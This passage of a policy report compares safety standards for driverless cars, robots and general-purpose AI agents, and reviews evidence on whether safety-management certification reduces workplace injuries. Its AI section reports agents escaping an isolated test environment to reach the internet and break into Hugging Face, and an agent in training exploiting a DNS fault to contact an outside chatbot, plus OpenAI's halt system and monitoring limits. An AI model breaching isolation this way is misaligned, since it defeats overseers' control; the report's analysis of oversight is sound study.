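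Under American self-certification, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet NHTSA's binding safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate defects and order recalls. But in May 2026 NHTSA still had no safety standard for automated driving, so manufacturers had nothing specific to certify about it. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy the GTR into its regulations. One obstacle is that federal law requires vehicle safety standards to be objective, and it is hard to write an objective test of whether an argument is convincing.

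American authorities therefore learn much of what they know about driverless cars after an incident. In January 2026, NHTSA opened an evaluation of a crash in Santa Monica, California, in which a driverless Waymo vehicle struck a student, who reported minor injuries. The NTSB is also investigating the crash.

### Arguments or fixed tests

The UN rules depend mainly on safety management, the safety case and monitoring. The Japanese co-chair of the working group told the World Forum in March 2026 that the rules rely less on strict test methods and pass-or-fail criteria, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

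Supporters argue that this lets manufacturers choose different technical solutions while still subjecting those solutions to scrutiny. A rule that required one arrangement of cameras could block a better arrangement. Fixed tests also cover only the situations their authors thought of, and a company can tune its product to them. Volkswagen did this with its diesel cars, whose software recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution during them.

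Crash statistics cannot easily replace the argument either. American roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars have a lower death rate. The manufacturer could hardly drive that far without first putting a large fleet on the road.

The main complaint about the approach is that "competent and careful human driver" is vague. A revised draft of the *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes it as a general concept, leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply it, and does not presume that any method is better than another. The choice of which human drivers to compare against can decide whether a fleet passes. Suppose that all human drivers average 3 injury crashes per million miles and sober, attentive drivers average 1.8 (illustrative figures).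 A fleet that averages 2 would pass if compared with all drivers but fail if compared with sober, attentive ones.

Regulators can make the phrase more precise. The UN's earlier rule on automated lane keeping, which Lexploria reproduces, sets a minimum gap to the car in front for each speed, such as 26.7 metres at 60 km/h. For conditions it does not specify, the rule uses the careful driver as the standard. It also includes a numerical model of such a driver, who takes 0.4 seconds to recognise a risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 g.

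That model was designed for cars cutting in on a motorway, but it gives a plausible answer for Tempe. The Volvo came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, 74 metres from where it hit the woman. The model driver would have stopped in about 55 metres. Someone would still have to justify the numbers, preferably a public authority, as with the robot's risk limit. Britain began this work in June 2026 with a consultation, the UK government's *Automated Vehicles Statement of Safety Principles* (2026), which covers how to identify careful and competent behaviour.

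Critics also doubt that regulators have the skill to judge a safety case. The document may run to thousands of pages, and its weakest point may be a statistical assumption or an omitted scenario. The company that wrote it knows far more about the system than regulators do.

An accident in military aviation supports the worry. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. A review led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers that destroyed it. The people responsible had largely assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. An independent adviser was involved but did not prevent the failure.

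Under mutual recognition, if one authority approves a car after a superficial review, other countries that apply the regulation generally have to accept the approval. The draft regulation included a provision on the competencies of approval authorities, but Britain's representative explained in January 2026 that it applied only to the authority granting an approval. Manufacturers could have a reason to apply to the least demanding authority, much as a company may prefer a lenient certification body. The working group has listed the mutual recognition provisions for review.

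In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, calls the rules a beginning rather than "definitive validation" of the technology. It wants regulators to watch real-world results closely and change the rules as evidence accumulates. It also warns against underestimating the demands on people who have to supervise or take over from a car, a reasonable concern after the Tempe crash.

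Authorities can require both a safety case and fixed tests. A safety case is better for rare and unforeseen situations, but a short list of compulsory tests could catch failures that should block approval regardless of the safety case. After the Tempe crash, the British research centre Thatcham Research sent a motorised dummy with a bicycle across a track in front of a standard Volvo of the same model, at the same speed. The Volvo's emergency brake either avoided the dummy or greatly reduced the impact speed. An authority could repeat that test in an afternoon and refuse to approve any car that did worse.

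## Applying the standards to general-purpose AI and software agents

A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can draft a letter, find a flaw in a computer program or plan an experiment. Its developer cannot list every use in advance, whereas a driverless taxi has one job and a mapped area in which to do it. Companies turn these models into software agents by connecting them to tools such as web browsers, email accounts and programs that run code. Organisational standards apply to the developers with few changes. The rules on risk are newer and leave many decisions to the developers, and most engineering standards for agents are still proposals.

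### What developers' certificates cover

Several large developers hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, but the scopes differ. Anthropic, which develops Claude, announced in January 2025 that Schellman, an accredited certification body, had certified its AI management system. The announcement described policies, testing, transparency measures and oversight rather than particular products. Microsoft has announced certification for named products, including its office assistants Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat. The certificate AWS announced in November 2024 covered four services: Amazon Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe.

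Bedrock lets customers use models from several developers, including Anthropic's Claude. Suppose the hospital uses Claude on Bedrock to build an agent that dispatches its delivery robots. AWS's certificate covers how AWS manages Bedrock, not how Anthropic trained the model. Neither company's certificate covers the hospital's decision to let the agent send emails or open patient records. The hospital would need to cover that decision in its own management system.

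A company can also take ideas from ISO/IEC 42001 without meeting all its requirements. OpenAI lists the standard among those that inform its Frontier Governance Framework, a public document on how it manages the most serious risks from its models. This claim is weaker than a certificate because no auditor has to confirm it.

### The EU code and California's law

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, explains how providers can meet their duties under the Act. Its chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk. A provider that signs the code must write a risk framework and assess each of these models for risks from cyberattacks, harmful manipulation,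 loss of human control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It must also send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why it considers the remaining risk acceptable.

The provider sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, as it would under the draft EN 18228. But the code normally requires independent evaluators to test the model as well. A provider can skip this independent testing if it cannot find qualified evaluators, or if the model is similar to one it has already shown to be safe.

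OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Providers may use the code to demonstrate compliance until there is a harmonised standard, but unlike such a standard, it gives them no presumption of conformity.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the website TensorFeed. These developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks and explain in it how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practice. The law does not require them to adopt any particular standard, so a developer could satisfy this provision by describing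 a modest use of ISO/IEC 42001.

However, the developer must also follow the framework it publishes, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. SB 53 therefore gives a company's own promises some legal force. It shares a weakness with management-system standards, since a company can limit its obligations by promising little. The maximum penalty is also small, at 0.2% of a year's revenue for a developer just above the revenue threshold and far less for the largest developers.

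OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to cover both the Californian law and the EU code, and other developers have their own policies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. They share features such as conditions for halting development and timetables for testing, but each manages risk differently. An auditor could confirm that two developers follow their own policies and still be unable to tell a customer which one accepts more risk.

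### Why an agent's failure rate is hard to state

The hospital's dispatching agent reads requests from the wards, checks stock, messages staff and can write short programs to solve unforeseen problems. (All figures for this agent are illustrative.) In tests, it handles 3,000 requests without a serious mistake. By the rule of three, its true rate of serious mistakes could still be almost 1 in 1,000. At 500 requests a day, that would mean one every two days.

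Even this weak assurance depends on the tests resembling real requests. Engineers testing the robot's backup stop can cover much of what matters by varying the dummy's height, the light and the floor. The agent has no such short list of conditions to test. In a ten-step task with 20 tools, it could call them in about 10 trillion different sequences (20^10), not counting what it might write in a message or a program. An attacker may also send it an email designed to mislead it, and will reuse any wording that works, so the failure rate depends partly on the attacker.

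A single failure rate would also combine very different mistakes, such as sending a robot to the wrong ward and emailing a thousand patients' records to a stranger. The hospital could set a separate limit for each hazard, but only for those it has thought of. As with the robot's two backup channels, adding a second agent to check the first would help less than expected if both used the same model.

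The operating domain is just as hard to define. A taxi's software can refuse to start outside its mapped area. The nearest equivalent for an agent is its permissions, which determine the files, accounts and networks it can reach. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models' hacking skills in an environment that it had tried to cut off from the internet. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the agents could reach an internal service that supplied software components. They used it to exchange messages and to reach the internet, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another as well. They then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Their operating domain therefore included everything they could do through the service, not just getting software components.

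Under ISO/IEC TR 5469, a general-purpose model with a direct role in a safety function would probably fall into Class III, for which no known set of methods reduces the risk enough. Engineers therefore have to put much of the protection outside the model, as with the robot's laser scanner.

### Halting a model within 35 seconds

The July break-in led OpenAI to tighten its own protections, which it set out in November 2026. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, the model stays in an isolated environment with no internet connection, and OpenAI monitors all its output. In internal deployment, staff use the model for real work, and the model can reach the internet and the company's messages and source code. External deployment is release to customers.

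At OpenAI, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. An internal safety group may examine these decisions, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI also brings in outside testers before it releases its most capable models. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model if the evidence is insufficient.

OpenAI wants the evidence to eventually take the form of a safety case. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. One difficulty is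 that training changes the model, so evidence about how it behaved last week may not hold next week, whereas the robot's brakes stay much the same between tests.

The most concrete of these protections is a system for stopping models during research. OpenAI's *Control Room* reports that the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It works in the shared infrastructure that runs the models, so researchers do not have to build a stop function into their programs. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay, which arises because computers keep a temporary copy of the permission to run.

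| | Robot's backup stop (illustrative) | OpenAI's Control Room |
|---|---|---|
| What the specification requires | Stop within 0.7 metres if a person is within 1 metre | Halt output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene |
| What sets it off | A sensor detects a person | A person or a monitoring system calls for a halt |
| What happens if the stop system fails | Springs close the brakes | The models' output stops |
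| What engineers measure | Stopping distance and the probability of failure on demand | The time to halt |
| Who can check | An outside assessor with a dummy and a tape measure | Mainly OpenAI, unless it gives an outsider access |

Control Room has some of the qualities of a good fail-safe function. It has a definite time limit, and a system breakdown causes a stop, as a power cut does with the robot's brakes. But 35 seconds is a response time, not a failure probability. To give Control Room anything like a safety integrity level, OpenAI would have to state how often the halt may fail when needed and support that figure with evidence from tests that someone outside the company could repeat.

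The 35 seconds also exclude the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do. On 20 September 2026 an agent in training exploited a faulty setting in the system that translates internet names into addresses, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took about two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers of blocking. If its monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, it now stops the job without waiting for a person to decide.

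The acceptable stopping time depends on what a system can do before it stops. A robot that took 35 seconds to stop would travel 35 metres at full speed. OpenAI has had 10,000 agents work together on a mathematical problem. If each took one action every two seconds (an illustrative rate), they would take 175,000 actions in the 35 seconds before a halt took effect. Halting a model's output also does not recall an email that an agent has already sent or end a program it has started on someone else's computer. A full fail-safe design would have to cover such actions too.

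### NIST's work on agents

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. The initiative supports standards written by industry, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on agents' security and identity. Identity matters because the hospital's pharmacy system has to check whether an order came from a nurse or from an agent acting for her, and what each is allowed to do.

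Its early documents were preparatory and contain no requirements for developers to meet. The centre had asked the public in January how to secure agents, and NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper in February on identifying agents and authorising their actions.

Identity and permissions are a sensible place to start because they are easy to test. An inspector can tell an agent to order morphine when it lacks permission to do so, and see whether the order goes through. It is much harder to test whether an agent with permission will use it properly.

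### Outside auditors by the end of December

While standards for agents are being written, the US government has asked developers to arrange their own checks. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord with the White House in September 2026 and, on 3 December, agreed deadlines for carrying it out. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, each company has until 31 December 2026 to set up an internal team and engage an outside auditor, both to monitor the safety of its models. By the same date, each must announce how it will introduce controls, including ones to ensure that models do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways. The companies must have minimum internal standards for these controls in place by 31 January 2027 and will aim to have an independent board committee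 review compliance by then.

Stan (2026) reported on 6 December, in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, that the pledges are still voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Auditors compare evidence with criteria, so it is odd that the companies may hire them a month before the minimum standards exist. Each company will also choose its own auditor, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did. If the six companies agreed on one published set of criteria, outsiders could at least compare the results. It would also help if a second team that the companies did not choose repeated some of the work.

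### What METR saw and what its readers saw

An auditor also needs access, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much depends on the terms of that access. The assessment examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If models improve faster, a developer has less time to find out whether each one is safe.

METR worked on the assessment for eleven weeks, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It held about fifteen interviews and took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR saw test scores for unreleased models and internal measurements from training. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and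 METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR had sole control of its conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

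METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are but have to trust METR about what is in them. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the assessment harder to check.

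Even so, the public learned things from METR that it would not have learned from Anthropic alone. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of the report's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

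In an earlier review, from May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR judged the report's evidence inadequate to support the conclusion that the risk was very low, but accepted the conclusion because other evidence, including METR's own tests, suggested that the model was not capable enough to cause the harm in question. A certificate that recorded only a pass or a fail would not have shown that METR accepted the conclusion but found the report's evidence for it inadequate.

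The amount of redaction is a poor guide to how open a company has been. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic redacted nothing, though it could have vetoed publication. METR saw far more material for its November assessment and had to leave out far more. One remedy would be to let a regulator or a second evaluator read the full version in confidence. Readers would still have to trust someone, but they would no longer depend on a single team that needs the developer's goodwill for access.

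### Standardising now or later

Some people would rather wait for better methods before writing detailed standards for general-purpose AI. A standard can take years to write and longer to replace, and companies that have built their procedures around it may resist changes. OpenAI's recent proposal for shared safety checks, summarised in ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), illustrates the risk. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing agreed thresholds, which would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

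If a standard relied on perplexity alone, a dangerous system could stay below the threshold, because a developer could make an agent much more capable through reinforcement learning, better tools or larger teams of agents without much improving its text prediction. OpenAI proposes to use perplexity alongside other tests, and has left the exact threshold open. A requirement to monitor what models write could also become less useful over time. Models are easier to monitor when they write down their intention to cheat, but the requirement would lose much of its value if they stopped writing it down.

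Waiting also has drawbacks. Developers keep training and releasing models in the meantime, and each decides for itself how much risk is acceptable and how much of the evidence outsiders may see. OpenAI argues that a developer can fall behind competitors if it holds back alone, which is a good reason for common rules. Methods may also mature more slowly without standards, because incidents are hard to learn from when every company records them differently.

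Standards bodies have the most reason to wait before setting numerical limits on failure, because nobody yet knows how to measure a meaningful failure rate for an open-ended agent. They have much less reason to delay requirements to log agents' actions, test how quickly a developer can halt them, report incidents and give reviewers defined rights of access. They could write those requirements now and put the less settled methods into Technical Specifications. IEC 61508 makes a similar distinction by requiring a calculated failure rate for random hardware failures but not for design faults.

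## Do certified organisations perform better?

A standard can be clear, well audited and enforceable in court and still not reduce harm. To find out whether it does, researchers have to compare the harm done by organisations that meet it with the harm they would probably have done otherwise. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard for AI. It came out only in December 2023, few organisations have held a certificate for long, and they keep no common record of the harm their AI systems do.

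Much of what companies publish about the standard comes from those that sell audits or advice. For instance, the certification body DQS describes how its client Idest was certified before advising its own customers on the standard. Such accounts can show what certification involves, but a company that sells certificates is unlikely to publicise one that made no difference.

Workplace safety offers much better evidence. OHSAS 18001, a management-system standard for occupational health and safety, appeared in 1999 and later became the basis for ISO 45001. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it requires procedures rather than a particular result, so a factory can conform whatever its injury rate. Governments and insurers count injuries at both certified and uncertified workplaces, so researchers can compare the two.

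### Why a simple comparison misleads

Certified factories could have fewer injuries than others even if certification did nothing to reduce them. Certification costs less for a factory that already keeps good records and repairs its machines promptly, so the safest firms may be the first to apply. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) found this selection effect in the United States, where OHSAS 18001 attracted workplaces that had fewer injuries than comparable ones.

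Selection can also make certified firms look less safe, because customers and regulators put more pressure on dangerous industries to certify. In a survey of 5,147 Spanish firms, Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues (2019), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents*, found that 45% of building firms had the certificate, compared with 29% of organisations in public administration and education. The building firms had about 150 minor accidents per 1,000 employees, and the organisations in public administration and education had about 18. Comparing all certified firms with all uncertified ones would therefore partly measure differences between industries. The Spanish and American findings are compatible, since dangerous industries may seek certificates more often while the safer firms within each industry do so first.

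Injury counts are unreliable too. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that its own survey picks up only 40% to 70% of workplace injuries, according to congressional testimony by David Michaels, who has led the federal workplace-safety agency. Certification could change that share in either direction. A factory that discouraged its staff from reporting injuries would seem to have become safer, while better recording could have the opposite effect. Suppose a factory has 100 injuries a year and records half of them. If certification cut the injuries to 80 but raised the recorded share to 70%, the factory would report 56 injuries instead of 50 and seem to have become more dangerous.

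Researchers use two methods to deal with selection. Matching pairs each certified firm with an uncertified one of similar size in the same line of work. Difference-in-differences compares how much each group's injury rate changed, because rates may be falling everywhere. The Institute for Work & Health's *Employers certified by COR programs have greater reduction in injury rates* (2019) explains that rates were falling in Canada, so the researchers asked whether they fell faster at certified firms.

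For example, suppose injuries fall from 20 to 14 per 1,000 workers at certified firms and from 25 to 20 at similar uncertified firms. After certification, the certified firms' injury rate is 30% lower than both the uncertified firms' rate and their own earlier rate. But the uncertified firms' rate also fell by 20%. The same improvement would have brought the certified firms to 16, so the estimated effect of certification is the fall from 16 to 14, or 12.5%.

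This estimate assumes that the two groups would otherwise have improved at the same pace. If a new factory manager applies for a certificate and also replaces the oldest machines, the estimated effect of the certificate will include the benefit of the new machines.

Random assignment would solve this problem, as it did in the Gujarat trial of pollution auditors. California's safety regulator inspects some randomly chosen workplaces, and Levine, Toffel and Johnson used this to test whether inspections improve safety, according to ISHN's *Study*, a trade-magazine report. None of the certification studies below had random assignment, because firms chose whether to apply.

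### Injury rates after certification

Viswanathan and colleagues combined records from some of the world's largest certification bodies with official injury data for American workplaces from 1995 to 2016. They analysed the data using matching and difference-in-differences.

Several Canadian studies did the same for the Certificate of Recognition (COR), which firms earn by passing an audit of their safety management system. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of an Occupational Health and Safety Management System Certification* (McLeod and Macpherson, 2024) compared 14,377 certified firms in Alberta with 11,338 similar uncertified ones between 2000 and 2015. Macpherson and McLeod (2026) compared 346 certified firms in Ontario with 310 others between 2009 and 2020. The table gives the Canadian results as rate ratios. A ratio of 0.86 means that the injury rate in certified firms was 14% lower than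 it would have been if it had followed the same trend as in the other firms. The range in brackets shows the uncertainty due to chance.

| Study | Type of injury | Estimated effect of certification |
|---|---|---|
| Viswanathan and colleagues, US | All recorded injuries and illnesses | 20% fewer |
| | Those leading to a job transfer or restricted work | 24% fewer |
| McLeod and Macpherson, Alberta | Lost-time (the worker misses work after the day of the injury) | 0.86 (0.83 to 0.88) |
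| | Disabling (lost-time, or the worker needs modified duties) | 0.97 (0.94 to 1.00) |
| Macpherson and McLeod, Ontario | Lost-time | 0.72 (0.63 to 0.84) |
| | High-impact | 0.80 (0.66 to 0.97) |
| | No-lost-time | 1.00 (0.92 to 1.08) |

The gap between the two Alberta ratios could arise because more injured people stay at work on modified duties. Suppose 100 workers have disabling injuries, of whom 50 miss work and 50 stay on with modified duties (an invented split). Applying the two ratios gives 97 disabling injuries, of which 43 are lost-time and 54 involve modified duties. More than half of the fall in lost-time injuries would then come from giving injured people modified duties, which may well be good for them but doesn't prevent the injuries.

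Firms in Alberta had a financial reason to do this. *An audit-based occupational health and safety recognition program* (McLeod, Macpherson and colleagues, 2018), an earlier report on the programme, explains that certified firms could receive up to 20% off their insurance premiums if they cut the cost of claims below a target. The report attributes some of the fall in lost-time injuries to more modified work. It also warns that certification may have been a marker of good practices firms already had. The results were more encouraging in the most recent period, 2011 to 2015, with lost-time injuries down by 21% and disabling injuries by 13%.

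Reclassification is a weaker explanation for the American result. If certified workplaces had just moved injured staff to lighter work, cases involving transfers and restrictions should have risen, but Viswanathan and colleagues found that they fell by 24%. The Ontario result is harder to interpret. The ratio of 1.00 for no-lost-time injuries suggests that firms did not relabel serious injuries as minor ones, but a fair number of relabelled claims could fit within the range of 0.92 to 1.08 if minor injuries are several times as common. The fall in high-impact injuries is better evidence of a real improvement, though Macpherson and McLeod caution that firms may have differed in ways the study could not measure.

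### Safer before the certificate

The clearest warning about selection comes from a Danish study, *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024), which compared 805 certified workplaces with 12,297 similar ones between 2010 and 2018. The certified workplaces had a 15% lower risk of severe accidents three years after certification, but their risk was already 14% lower two years before it. They did not improve on other reportable accidents either.

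*Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program* (Sivaraj, Macpherson and McLeod, 2026) lists the Danish finding as a 15% reduction, alongside the American estimate of 20% to 24%. The Danish figure is easy to misread, because almost all of that 15% existed before certification.

Dyreborg and colleagues point out that the workplaces may have improved while preparing for certification. In that case the standard would deserve some credit for improvements made before the certificate was issued. But two years is a long time to prepare, so selection probably explains at least part of the early advantage.

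Certification may also have achieved less in Denmark because the law already requires all workplaces to carry out risk assessments. Denmark's labour inspectorate also exempted certified workplaces from inspection visits (Madsen, Thorsen and colleagues, 2022, *Differences in occupational health and safety efforts between adopters and non-adopters*). If inspections prevent accidents, the Danish study measured the benefit of a management system minus the benefit of the inspections it replaced. A government that offers certified robot manufacturers fewer inspections could unintentionally offset the benefit of certification in the same way.

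The Spanish survey found only a weak link between certification and safety. Certified firms had 54 minor accidents per 1,000 employees, compared with 62 at other firms, and 0.8 serious accidents, compared with 1.3. Neither difference was statistically significant on its own. After allowing for industry and size, Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues found slightly fewer minor accidents at certified firms, but certification, industry and size together explained less than 5% of the variation between firms.

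Fatal accidents were more common at certified firms, at 0.59 per 1,000 employees compared with 0.05. Deaths at work are so rare that a few can produce such a gap. The averages appear to give each firm equal weight. If so, one death at a firm with ten employees would add 0.05 to the average for the 1,898 certified firms, as much as the rate for uncertified firms. The excess was concentrated in mining and manufacturing and was mostly not statistically significant in other industries.

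The survey also covered each firm only once, so it cannot show whether certification came before or after a bad accident. A firm might seek a certificate because someone died. The share of firms counted as certified, about 37%, also seems high for a sample in which more than a quarter of firms had fewer than ten employees. The researchers checked managers' answers against outside records where they could, but some managers may have confused having a safety system with having a certificate for it.

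### Where certification seems to help

In Canada, large firms gained more from certification than small ones. Alberta's version of the audit for firms with up to ten employees had little or no effect on injuries. Most of those firms scored close to 100%, so the scores could not be used to tell good firms from bad ones.

In British Columbia's construction industry, however, firms with audit scores between 96% and 100% had clearly lower injury rates than firms that scored the minimum of 80%, according to the Institute for Work & Health. Six of the audit's 14 elements accounted for most of the difference, especially investigating and reporting incidents, and assessing and controlling hazards. This suggests that an auditor of the hospital's robot programme should spend more time on near-misses than on the wording of the AI policy. Certificates would also be more useful if they listed a score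 for each element instead of only a pass.

Results for particular industries are less consistent. Ontario's COR programme had an effect in construction but none outside it. A newer Ontario scheme, which pays firms for each safety topic they complete and does not require a whole system, shows nearly the opposite pattern. Sivaraj and colleagues found that, among 1,680 firms that enrolled in 2019 to 2021, manufacturers cut lost-time injuries by 17% relative to similar firms, while construction firms showed no clear effect. Across all industries, the reduction was 9% for the first group to enrol and 11% for the second, but only after the researchers excluded COVID-19 cases.

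Healthcare firms did not benefit. In the fourth year their lost-time injury rate was 41% higher than expected from the comparison firms' trend, though the pandemic put exceptional strain on hospitals and the difference was smaller when COVID-19 cases were excluded. Firms that had taken part in an earlier safety programme did not improve either, perhaps because they already had in place much of what the scheme taught.

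There is some evidence that procedures matter most in complex operations. Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, studied 211 American manufacturers and found that safety improved more where operations were complex and tightly coupled, meaning that a fault in one step quickly affects the next. A fleet of robots that receives the same software overnight is tightly coupled in this sense. But Lo and colleagues measured safety by rule violations, according to Madsen and colleagues, and a firm can break fewer rules without injuring fewer people.

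A standard may have a smaller effect on safety if safety is not its main subject. In *Quality Management and Job Quality*, Levine and Toffel (2010) followed a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies, some of which adopted ISO 9001, the general quality standard. The adopters were much more likely to survive, and their sales, employment and wages grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. A company that adopted ISO/IEC 42001 mainly to make its robots punctual might likewise improve punctuality without improving safety much.

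### Certificates without changed practice

Madsen and colleagues describe how supporters expect management-system standards to prevent injuries. An audit finds weak procedures, the organisation improves them, the better procedures lead to practical precautions, and fewer people get hurt. In the hospital, an audit might lead to a rule that the robot manager must approve software updates, and she might then reject one that would have caused a broken hip. But if she signs every form without reading it, the improved procedure doesn't make patients any safer.

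Organisations sometimes adopt a standard to look respectable while their daily work carries on as before. Researchers call this decoupling, or symbolic adoption. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, lists new regulation, Microsoft's supplier requirements, customer trust and competitive advantage among the reasons to seek ISO/IEC 42001 certification. A company can gain most of these advantages from the certificate alone, so it has an incentive to adopt the standard without changing how it works.

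Madsen and colleagues tried to measure how common decoupling is. They surveyed 630 certified and 1,917 uncertified Danish workplaces with safety committees, and scored each on its procedures and on practical precautions such as safety instruction and reducing physical risks. They counted a workplace as weak on either measure if its score fell within the range of the bottom 40% of uncertified workplaces.

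| | Certified | Uncertified |
|---|---|---|
| Strong on procedures and precautions | 69% | 45% |
| Strong on procedures, weak on precautions | 15% | 15% |
| Weak on procedures, strong on precautions | 10% | 15% |
| Weak on both | 7% | 25% |

Madsen and colleagues suggest that window dressing probably explains some of the 15% of certified workplaces with strong procedures and weak precautions. But the same share of uncertified workplaces, which had no certificate to protect, also fits that description. Among workplaces with strong procedures, weak precautions were less common at certified ones (18%) than at uncertified ones (25%). So certification does not seem to lead most workplaces to substitute paperwork for prevention. The 7% of certified workplaces that were weak on both should concern auditors more, since an audit ought to have caught them.

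Managers and employee representatives reported on their own workplaces in the survey, and those at certified workplaces know the approved answers, so their scores may be somewhat too high. The largest gap was in making safety part of ordinary management, where certified workplaces scored 87 out of 100 and others scored 60. For reducing physical risks, the scores were 55 and 45. Certified workplaces therefore differed from others more in management than in the conditions that hurt people. The later Danish study found that even a real difference in precautions need not lead to a further fall in accidents.

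Aravind and Christmann (2011) examined decoupling under ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, and asked whether the quality of implementation affects a facility's environmental performance. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues cite this paper among several which conclude that the effect of such standards depends largely on how an organisation implements them, especially on whether managers and employees take part. An average across all certified firms can hide these differences. If certification cut injuries by 30% at half of a group of equally dangerous firms and had no effect at the other half, the average reduction would be 15%, although no firm would have had that result.

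### How far the evidence applies to autonomous systems

The workplace studies suggest that certified organisations are, on average, somewhat better managed. They are weaker evidence that certification causes the difference, and they provide little information about any one machine. A hospital choosing between two similar robots could count an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in a manufacturer's favour, but it should give much more weight to a test of how the robots stop.

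Caution is warranted partly because the harm from autonomous systems often falls on outsiders. An employer notices when its workers are injured, because it loses their labour and may pay higher insurance premiums. The workers can also complain to a safety committee. A manufacturer may never hear about a hospital patient whom its robot frightened or bruised. ISO 14001 is a closer parallel in this respect, since pollution also harms people outside the company. The studies of symbolic adoption are also a closer parallel, because a company has less to lose from weak precautions when someone else suffers the consequences.

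Another difficulty is that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may not cover a manufacturer's robots, whereas a factory's safety certificate normally covers the work that injures people there. A study that treated all ISO/IEC 42001 certificate holders alike would mix manufacturers that had applied the standard to their robots with manufacturers that had not, and would probably underestimate any effect.

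The effect of certification is much harder to measure when harms are rare. A study comparing two equal groups would need about 640 injuries in total to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction at the usual significance level. In the earlier example, a robot that just met its limit caused 0.00025 serious injuries a year. Researchers would need to observe about 2.8 million robot-years, or 280,000 robots for ten years, to detect a 20% reduction in that rate. Workplace researchers had data on thousands of firms with frequent injuries, and even they could conclude little about deaths.

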